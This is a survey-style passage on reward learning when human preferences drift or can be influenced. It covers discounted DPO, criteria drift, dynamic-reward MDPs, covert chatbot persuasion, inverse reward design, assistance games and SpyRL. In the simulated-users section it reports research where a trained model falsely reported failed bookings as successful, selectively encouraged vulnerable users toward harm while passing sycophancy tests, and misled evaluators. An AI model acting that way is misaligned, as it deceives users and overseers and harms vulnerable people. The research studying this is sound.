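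| 1 week | 48% | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 weeks | 49.5% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 9 weeks | 52% | 4 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 16 weeks | 55.5% | 7.5 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

A four-week window is best here. With a nine-week window, the company would probably keep the trick after most viewers had turned against it. If tastes changed a tenth as fast, the best window would be 17 weeks, so choosing a window requires some idea of how fast tastes are changing.

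Discounting keeps every label but multiplies its weight by a factor γ for each week of age. With γ = 0.95, a label counts half as much after 13 or 14 weeks. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) gives a formula for choosing γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

γ = 1 − ¼ √(number of changes / number of rounds)

This gives 0.95 for 20 changes in 500 rounds and 0.984 for 10 changes in 2,500. Again, someone has to estimate the number of changes in advance.

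Change detection suits sudden shifts. It compares recent labels with older ones and discards the older ones if the difference is too large to be chance. In the demo example, the difference between one week and the next has a random error of about 7 points, so a sudden 10-point drop could easily go unnoticed. Comparing each four-week period with the one before reduces the random error to 3.5 points, but it can delay detection by a month.

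All these tools need new labels. For language models, these can come from the last step of RLHF, which collects new pairs of responses from the current policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each round adds a pair to the existing dataset, so outdated preferences stay in the data. If preferences change after 50 rounds, it takes another 50 rounds to collect as many new labels as old ones.

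New labels also need to cover options that the policy has nearly abandoned. Researchers study this problem with bandits, simple tasks in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for that option. The learner's regret is the reward it loses by not always picking the best option. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that if a method's regret grows only logarithmically when rewards are fixed, its regret over T rounds is at least of order T/log T when rewards can change. That is close to losing a constant amount every round. Such a method rarely tries options that have looked bad, so it is slow to notice when one becomes good. Similarly, a policy that never opens a demo with the trick gets no evidence that the trick has come back into fashion.

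### How much drift a learner can follow

In a duelling bandit, the learner shows two of K options in each round and finds out only which one won. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, measured regret against whichever option was best at each moment. If preferences switch S times in T rounds, their algorithm's regret is at most about

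√(SKT)

ignoring constants and logarithms. The average per round is √(SK/T). Four times as many switches therefore double the average regret, and the learner needs four times as many rounds to bring it back down. Saha and Gupta also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better.

*ANACONDA* (2022) points out that if preferences can change without restriction, no learner can bring its average regret down to zero in the worst case. However, the amount of change does not always need to be known in advance. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) describes methods for ordinary bandits that achieve the best possible regret rate without taking the number of changes as an input.

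Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied discounting to language models. They assume a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards can change over time, and they multiply the DPO loss for each preference pair by

γ^(age of the label)

so that training concentrates on recent opinions. For a simplified class of policies, they proved that regret is at most of order

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

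where d is the number of parameters, B limits the total drift and n is the number of pairs. For a given amount of drift, halving this bound takes 16 times as many pairs. Standard bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root of n, so halving them takes only four times as many.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b with simulated drift. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the older pairs and another labelled the newer ones. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, discounting predicted current preferences more accurately than ordinary DPO, by as much as 20 per cent. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well. In another experiment, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting was more than 60 per cent accurate, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Adding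 the date to each prompt made little difference.

These results show that discounting can work, but a switch between two reward models is much more clear-cut than a change in public taste. In a further experiment, the researchers set γ using the date of the switch, which a company wouldn't know.

### Learning what one wants by grading

People can also change their minds when nothing around them has changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs.

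Some participants came to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained on the least stable people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher than those trained on the most stable people's. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness. But it's hard to tell these apart from choices alone, because someone who starts to consider fewer facts may have worked out what matters or may just want to finish the survey.

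In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people revise their standards as they graded. Nine professionals who worked with language models used a tool called EvalGen to check a model's attempts to extract the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants edited them and marked outputs good or bad, and the tool then looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

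Shankar and colleagues found what they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another had to rethink a rule about hashtags after seeing the model write "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike".

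One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Grades can therefore look stable while the grader's opinion is changing.

A rubric fixed before training may leave out criteria that matter. If people miss criteria in a task as simple as extracting names, they will probably miss more for a goal like "engaging". Training also makes the policy write new kinds of output, which may reveal criteria that nobody could have thought of at the start. Still, a rubric written in advance can be useful, as the human-written criteria in RubricBench were.

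Relaxing a rubric criterion from "all proper nouns" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to what the model can already do. If a developer relaxes a criterion whenever the model fails it, the score will rise even if the outputs don't improve.

A sensible compromise is to grade a sample of outputs before writing the rubric, then revise the rubric at set points during training. One participant who had skipped the early grading recommended doing it. GRPO still works with these revisions as long as all the answers in a group are graded with the same version. To measure progress across versions, the developer has to regrade the old outputs with the new rubric.

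### When changing the user pays

A system that learns from people's reactions can also raise its reward by changing the people. Theorists usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has these parts:

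- a set of states s of the world
- a set of cognitive states θ, each covering a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at one time
- a set of actions a
- a rule that gives the probability of the next s and θ, given the current s, θ and a
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

An action can change both the world and the person who judges that action. Before training starts, someone has to decide which reward function R_θ scores each step.

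In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 for each one after that. Suppose doing nothing earns 0. If Bob's opinion at the time determines each reward, showing him conspiracy theories for n steps earns

−100 + 100(n − 1)

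The total is −100 for one step, 0 for two, 100 for three and 800 for ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the highest total by converting Bob. The original Bob would score the same ten steps at −1,000 and the converted Bob at +1,000.

The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob is right. The numbers could be exactly the same if, instead of conspiracy theories, the system offered lessons in a subject that a student dreads and then comes to love. Most people would want the system to teach the student. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal model alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

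### Eight objectives and their faults

They compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
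| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
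| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that several of these objectives resemble existing methods. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

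A system that optimizes a person's initial reward earns no extra reward by getting their later self to approve of what it does, but it can still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves this initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now rates every step at −10.

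Limiting how far ahead the system plans would protect Bob, because converting him reduces total reward over one step and leaves it unchanged over two. But clickbait raises the immediate reward and reduces the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") permits a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out the dreaded lessons if the student's initial self would consider them worse than doing nothing.

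"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. For a social media feed, it could mean showing an empty page or a chronological list, and these would affect people differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Their small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would.

### Models trained on simulated users

Later in 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues) tested whether training on user feedback would teach a model to manipulate people. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this feedback, using a method related to DPO that needs only single replies marked good or bad.

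Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to report failed bookings as successful, because users couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

The researchers then made most of the users in the therapy-style conversations respond well to honest advice. Only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and gave them harmful encouragement, but behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

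Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations often helped. But in the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

Much of this is the model gaming the feedback without changing what people want. A false confirmation, for example, changes only what the user believes about the booking. In the case closest to Bob's, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to play down the risks, and more users tried it. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic.

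The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how common such users are. They do show that a small group of them can be enough for a model to learn that behaviour. Some evidence also comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right, and OpenAI later released a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

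### Covert persuasion of real people

AI systems can change people's minds in open conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that these systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Whether a chatbot can change people's minds unnoticed during ordinary use is a separate question.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot on 3,160 registered American voters. Participants first used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot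 that openly argued against their view.

| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on support for the payment could be zero.

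The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But this explains only part of the difference in effect between the covert and open conversations. For people who received a covert argument because of the hidden instructions, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

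Targets of covert persuasion were more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less inclined to keep using it, so a reward for return visits would discourage covert persuasion a little. However, a reward model scored replies written under the covert instructions 0.41 standard deviations higher than replies written under the open instructions. Training on that reward model would discourage open persuasion, which was the style that worked.

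This is good evidence that a company can't easily shift opinion on a chosen issue by adding a hidden instruction. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because Velez and colleagues didn't train the chatbot to persuade. They also fixed the topic and made the chatbot argue against each user's existing view. Training a policy on approval could steer it toward whichever topics, tactics and users bring the most reward, and agreeing with people usually wins their approval more easily than arguing with them.

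## Learning from demonstrations, words and hidden answers instead of quality scores

A policy that learns from approval can exploit whoever gives it. Some methods avoid asking anyone how good an output is and learn from other evidence, but each relies on an assumption of its own:

| Method | What replaces the score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recordings of people doing the task | The people did it well, and the policy will meet similar situations |
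| Inverse reinforcement learning | The same recordings | The people's behaviour reveals their goal |
| Inverse reward design | A reward that somebody wrote | It works in the situations its author had in mind |
| Assistance games | What the user does while the system helps | The system can predict how users behave |
| Feedback-conditional training | Written comments | The comments are honest, and the model understands them |
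| Interaction-grounded learning | Reactions whose meaning nobody has labelled | Reactions depend on satisfaction and little else |
| Self-verifiable games | A fact that the game hides | Outputs reveal the fact through their quality |

### Copying experts and inferring their goals

Imitation is ordinary supervised learning. For each situation in a recording, the network learns to make the person's action more likely. Every recorded action counts equally, regardless of its importance. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes an imitation policy that was supposed to build a waterfall in the video game Minecraft. It learned to walk to waterfalls but rarely made one, presumably because pouring the water is a tiny fraction of what players do. Small mistakes also add up, because they lead the policy into situations that the recordings don't cover.

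Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the person's behaviour is close to the best possible, then trains a policy on that reward. In principle the reward can guide the policy where nobody has demonstrated anything. But many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a presenter always shows her product live instead of playing a recording, and her live demos have always been shorter. Both of these rewards fit:

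- 1 for a live demo, 0 for a recording
- 1 for the shorter option, 0 for the longer one

They disagree as soon as a recording is shorter. A reward of 0 for everything also fits, because no other choice would then beat hers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit equally well even with unlimited data.

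*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) adapts the idea to language models. A critic learns to tell expert answers from the policy's answers, while the policy learns to write answers that the critic can't tell apart from an expert's. But the critic may learn to recognise style instead of quality. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to prevent this by treating a model's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's final answer. It also inserts errors into expert reasoning and treats the result as bad, so that expert style alone isn't rewarded. Essays have no final answer to compare, but a researcher could still create bad examples by deliberately making good essays worse.

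### The BASALT contests

The MineRL BASALT contests tested such methods on goals that nobody could write as a formula. The organisers supplied no reward and described four Minecraft tasks in plain English: find a cave, build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's style. *BEDD* (2023) notes that an agent needs human data or feedback even to identify such a task.

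*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest. According to *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022), teams received 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task. They could use any method. Human judges watched videos of two submitted agents at a time and chose the agent that had done the task better. A rating system for games turned thousands of these choices into scores. The organisers then retrained the entries in contention for a prize, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback, to check that the new agents behaved like the originals.

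The top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, compared with −0.21 for the organisers' imitation policy. Their methods differed widely:

- KAIROS wrote the order of the steps by hand and used imitation mainly for walking around. It also labelled about 82,000 images to train a network that recognises caves, mountains and water.
- Obsidian used a form of inverse reinforcement learning called IQ-Learn, with no data except the recordings.
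- NotYourRL trained a reward model on pairs of clips. To save time, it labelled them automatically, ranking human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones.

NotYourRL's reward model predicted these labels with over 80 per cent accuracy on every task. Training on it still brought no visible improvement, apparently because telling a person's play from a machine's didn't provide enough information about the task. The team submitted a policy trained by imitation instead.

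For the 2022 contest, OpenAI helped to release more than 600 hours of recordings and supplied VPT, a model that could already move around Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, also had two expert players attempt the tasks:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.13 |
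| voggite (third) | 0.06 |
| Imitation policy | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp again combined image recognition with hand-written scripts, including some for putting up walls and doors. UniTeam searched the recordings for the situation most like the current one and copied what the person did next. Voggite improved the imitation policy by giving more weight to rare actions, such as emptying the bucket. KAIROS combined IQ-Learn with a reward learned from people's choices between videos, and finished just below plain imitation. Training was limited to four days on one modest graphics processor, so this result isn't strong evidence against learned rewards. But the winner performed closer to the imitation policy than to either human, and it owed much of its lead to rules people wrote for these particular tasks.

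More recent work has narrowed the gap on two of the tasks. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, introduced a method called Mirror, which needs neither a reward nor a record of the keys that people pressed. It works as follows:

1. A video model, trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft play and then on videos of the task, predicts what an expert's screen would show next.
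2. A second network guesses which keys and mouse movements would produce that picture. The agent carries them out with some random variation.
3. The second network learns from what the action really produced, whether or not it matched the plan.

If the agent fails to break a block, the video model keeps proposing a broken block until a random action succeeds, and the second network then learns that action. After five hours of play in the game, Mirror had these success rates:

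| Task | Mirror | GoUp's scripts | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 91% | 100% |

No other learned method in the comparison ever made a waterfall, and none completed the pen or the house. These figures measure success, not which waterfall people found more beautiful. The method also doesn't train the agent to build a better waterfall than the people in its videos did.

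### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design uses a written reward, instead of demonstrations, as evidence of the goal. To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to e^(βV)

Here V is the average true reward that a system would earn by following the written reward in the situations its designer had in mind. The constant β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards.

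In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. A possible true reward that treats lava as harmless gives the same V as one that treats it as deadly, because the designer's situations contain no lava. The written reward is therefore no evidence about whether lava is dangerous, and the robot should remain unsure even though that reward has no penalty for lava.

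Suppose the robot meets lava on the direct route to its target. That route is worth 10 if lava is harmless and 0 if it is deadly, while a detour is worth 8 in either case. A robot that follows the reward exactly as written crosses the lava. So does one that maximises average reward and assigns a 10 per cent chance to lava being deadly, since the direct route then averages 9. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the detour. Maximising worst-case reward is one of several cautious rules listed in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such caution kept the robot out of the lava in a small simulated world.

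A worst-case rule has the drawback of avoiding harmless new things as well as dangerous ones. The method also assumes that the written reward works in familiar situations. In the grid experiment by Booth and colleagues, five of the 30 participants wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layout, so this kind of inference would have started from bad evidence.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

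An assistance game needs no written reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward that only the human knows. Watching the person or asking a question can be worth the delay because it reduces the robot's uncertainty about that reward. The robot gains nothing by fooling the person, because its score depends on the true goal and not on the person's approval. The person also has a reason to teach the robot. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found such teaching in the solutions to larger games.

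To learn from what a person does, the robot needs a model of how people act on their goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified Minecraft without seeing the plan, which is one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The reward is +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

PPO failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the plan and the player's next action, then used these predictions to search for helpful moves.

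They also compared ways of modelling the player. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly. They chose to combine the two, using imitation to suggest actions and planning to choose among them.

With this simulated player, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation built 3 per cent. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation assistant 1.7, and an expert human helper 4.0. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one extra block, it removed the rest.

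This is good evidence that a system can work under uncertainty about a goal, but the simulator contained every plan and could score every block. Errors in a story can't be counted that way. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest drawing goals from a collection of written task descriptions and having another language model judge whether the assistant achieved them. The assistant would then have less reason to fool its user, but it could still learn to fool the judge.

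### Training on comments instead of scores

A comment such as "correct but long-winded" contains more information than a score of 0.8. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on the comment itself. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy, because it writes an answer to fit a given comment:

1. The model answers each prompt, and a reviewer comments on the answers.
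2. Training places the comment before the prompt and teaches the model to reproduce the answer that received it. Bad answers are useful here too, because the model learns them together with the criticism they earned.
3. The model then writes new answers with praise placed before the prompt. The reviewer comments on these answers, and the model trains on the new pairs.
4. Step 3 repeats.

In theory, step 2 produces this policy for a prompt x, answer y and comment c:

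π(y|x, c) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × P(c|x, y)

Suppose the original model writes a brief explanation and a rambling one equally often. The reviewer calls the brief one "clear and concise" 80 per cent of the time and the rambling one 20 per cent of the time. Given that comment, the new policy writes the brief explanation 80 per cent of the time, since 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 1 and a reward equal to log P(c|x, y), the log of the chance that an answer draws the chosen praise. The method therefore still has an implicit reward, although nobody computes it. Asking for praised answers should produce flattery if reviewers praise it.

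Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. Training on the reviewer's comments worked about as well as training on its numerical scores. The method raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent after step 2 and to 38.7 after the later rounds. GRPO, using scores from the same reviewer, reached 38.4. On general reasoning, the new method scored 47.8 and the best version with GRPO scored 47.5.

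The model learned what the comments meant. On one test it scored 68.5 per cent when the researchers asked for an answer that would earn praise, and 17.1 per cent when they asked for one that a reviewer would call incoherent. Comments in the style of an ordinary user still helped, but by 2.5 points less than those in the style of a professional reviewer. Praise for being concise made the answers shorter with each round, and training became unstable.

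The title is slightly overstated. The researchers used the reviewer's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise, and they chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question for the first stage. They tested the method only on problems with checkable answers, so its value for writing remains unknown.

### Reactions that nobody has labelled

A language model can already interpret comments, but it may not be able to interpret a nod, a pause or a click. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and observes a reaction. A hidden reward of 0 or 1 records whether the action was right, and the learner has to infer it from the reaction. In one illustration, the learner sees a picture of the reward but isn't told how to read it.

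The original method assumes that the reaction depends only on the hidden reward. Suppose satisfied users nod 90 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users 20 per cent, whatever the topic or reply. If random replies satisfy one user in ten, 27 per cent of users nod. A policy that always satisfied them would raise this to 90 per cent. The learner can therefore look for a reaction that some policy makes much more common than random replies do. It also has to know which reaction means success, since it could equally learn to make everyone frown. If random replies are known to fail usually, the rarer reaction is more likely to mean success.

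Real reactions often break this assumption. Meta AI's users sent hearts when the chatbot said goodbye, so the reaction depended on the kind of reply as well as its quality. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) allows for this. It assumes only that the situation doesn't affect the reaction once the action and the hidden reward are fixed. But Meta also found that romantic role-play attracted more positive reactions than other chats, which breaks this weaker assumption too. Both versions are also far simpler than conversation. The original setting has a fixed list of actions, while a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of replies.

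### Turning writing into a game with a known answer

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to give subjective tasks a hidden answer that can be checked. In their game, SpyRL, five language-model players each write a summary or story. Four work from a complete report or story prompt, while the fifth, the spy, works from a copy with 20 per cent hidden. All five then read one another's work and vote on who the spy is.

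The game knows who the spy is, so a voter earns 1 for a correct vote and 0 otherwise. Writers lose reward when others suspect them. If the spy gets m votes and the four informed writers average a votes each, the rewards are

spy = −β(m − a)

informed writer = β(m − a)/4 − λ(own votes − a)

where β and λ set the strength of each part. Take both as 1, and suppose the spy gets three votes, one informed writer gets two and the rest get none. Then a is 0.5 and the spy earns −2.5. The informed writer whom others suspected earns −0.875, and the other three earn 1.125 each. The five rewards add up to zero. Training then subtracts the usual reward for each role, since the spy has the harder job, and improves the writers and voters in turn.

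Ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts. They preferred stories from Qwen3-4B trained with SpyRL to those from the untrained model on 80 per cent of prompts from one collection and 85 per cent from another. In an automatic comparison, the SpyRL model's stories won slightly under half the time against those of a model trained on rubrics with GPT-4o as the judge. The judge cost about $900, but the rubric-trained model had only 50 rounds of training, compared with 100 for SpyRL.

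### Whether winning requires good writing

Winning the summary game requires some of the skills needed to write a good summary. The spy, who can't see a fifth of the report, will probably miss findings that the other players include, so writing a complete and accurate summary helps a player avoid suspicion. Readability may not help, since a dull summary that covers everything shouldn't look like the spy's.

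The link is weaker for stories. The voters see the full prompt and can check each story against it, so an original story that wanders from the prompt may attract more votes than a conventional one that follows it. Yet the students and the automatic judges found some of the largest gains in novelty and emotion.

The instructions probably explain part of this. They tell informed writers to include subtext, a turning point and fresh imagery, and they tell voters to suspect stories that are shallow, badly constructed or unoriginal. The voters are therefore LLM judges with a short rubric. Their votes are checked against the known answer, but the writers' rewards still depend on the voters' opinions, and Wang and colleagues label these rewards "non-verifiable" in their outline of the algorithm.

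Checking votes against the known answer can still improve the judging. A voter that always suspects short stories will lose reward if the spy's stories are no shorter than the others. But the same reward teaches voters to ignore any aspect of quality that doesn't help them find the spy.

Wang and colleagues report that, over 100 games of each kind, players who got more votes had written worse texts, as judged by GPT-4o. Much of this pattern could come from the spy, who may both write the worst text and get the most votes. Comparing only the four informed writers would better test whether votes measure writing quality.

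Removing the spy reduced the gains in mathematics, where players write and solve problems based on a source text. Accuracy on one test rose from 68.2 to 79.5 per cent with the full game, but only to 71.6 per cent without a spy. Wang and colleagues don't report results for stories without the spy or without the quality criteria in the instructions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement in writing came from the hidden answer and how much from the criteria.
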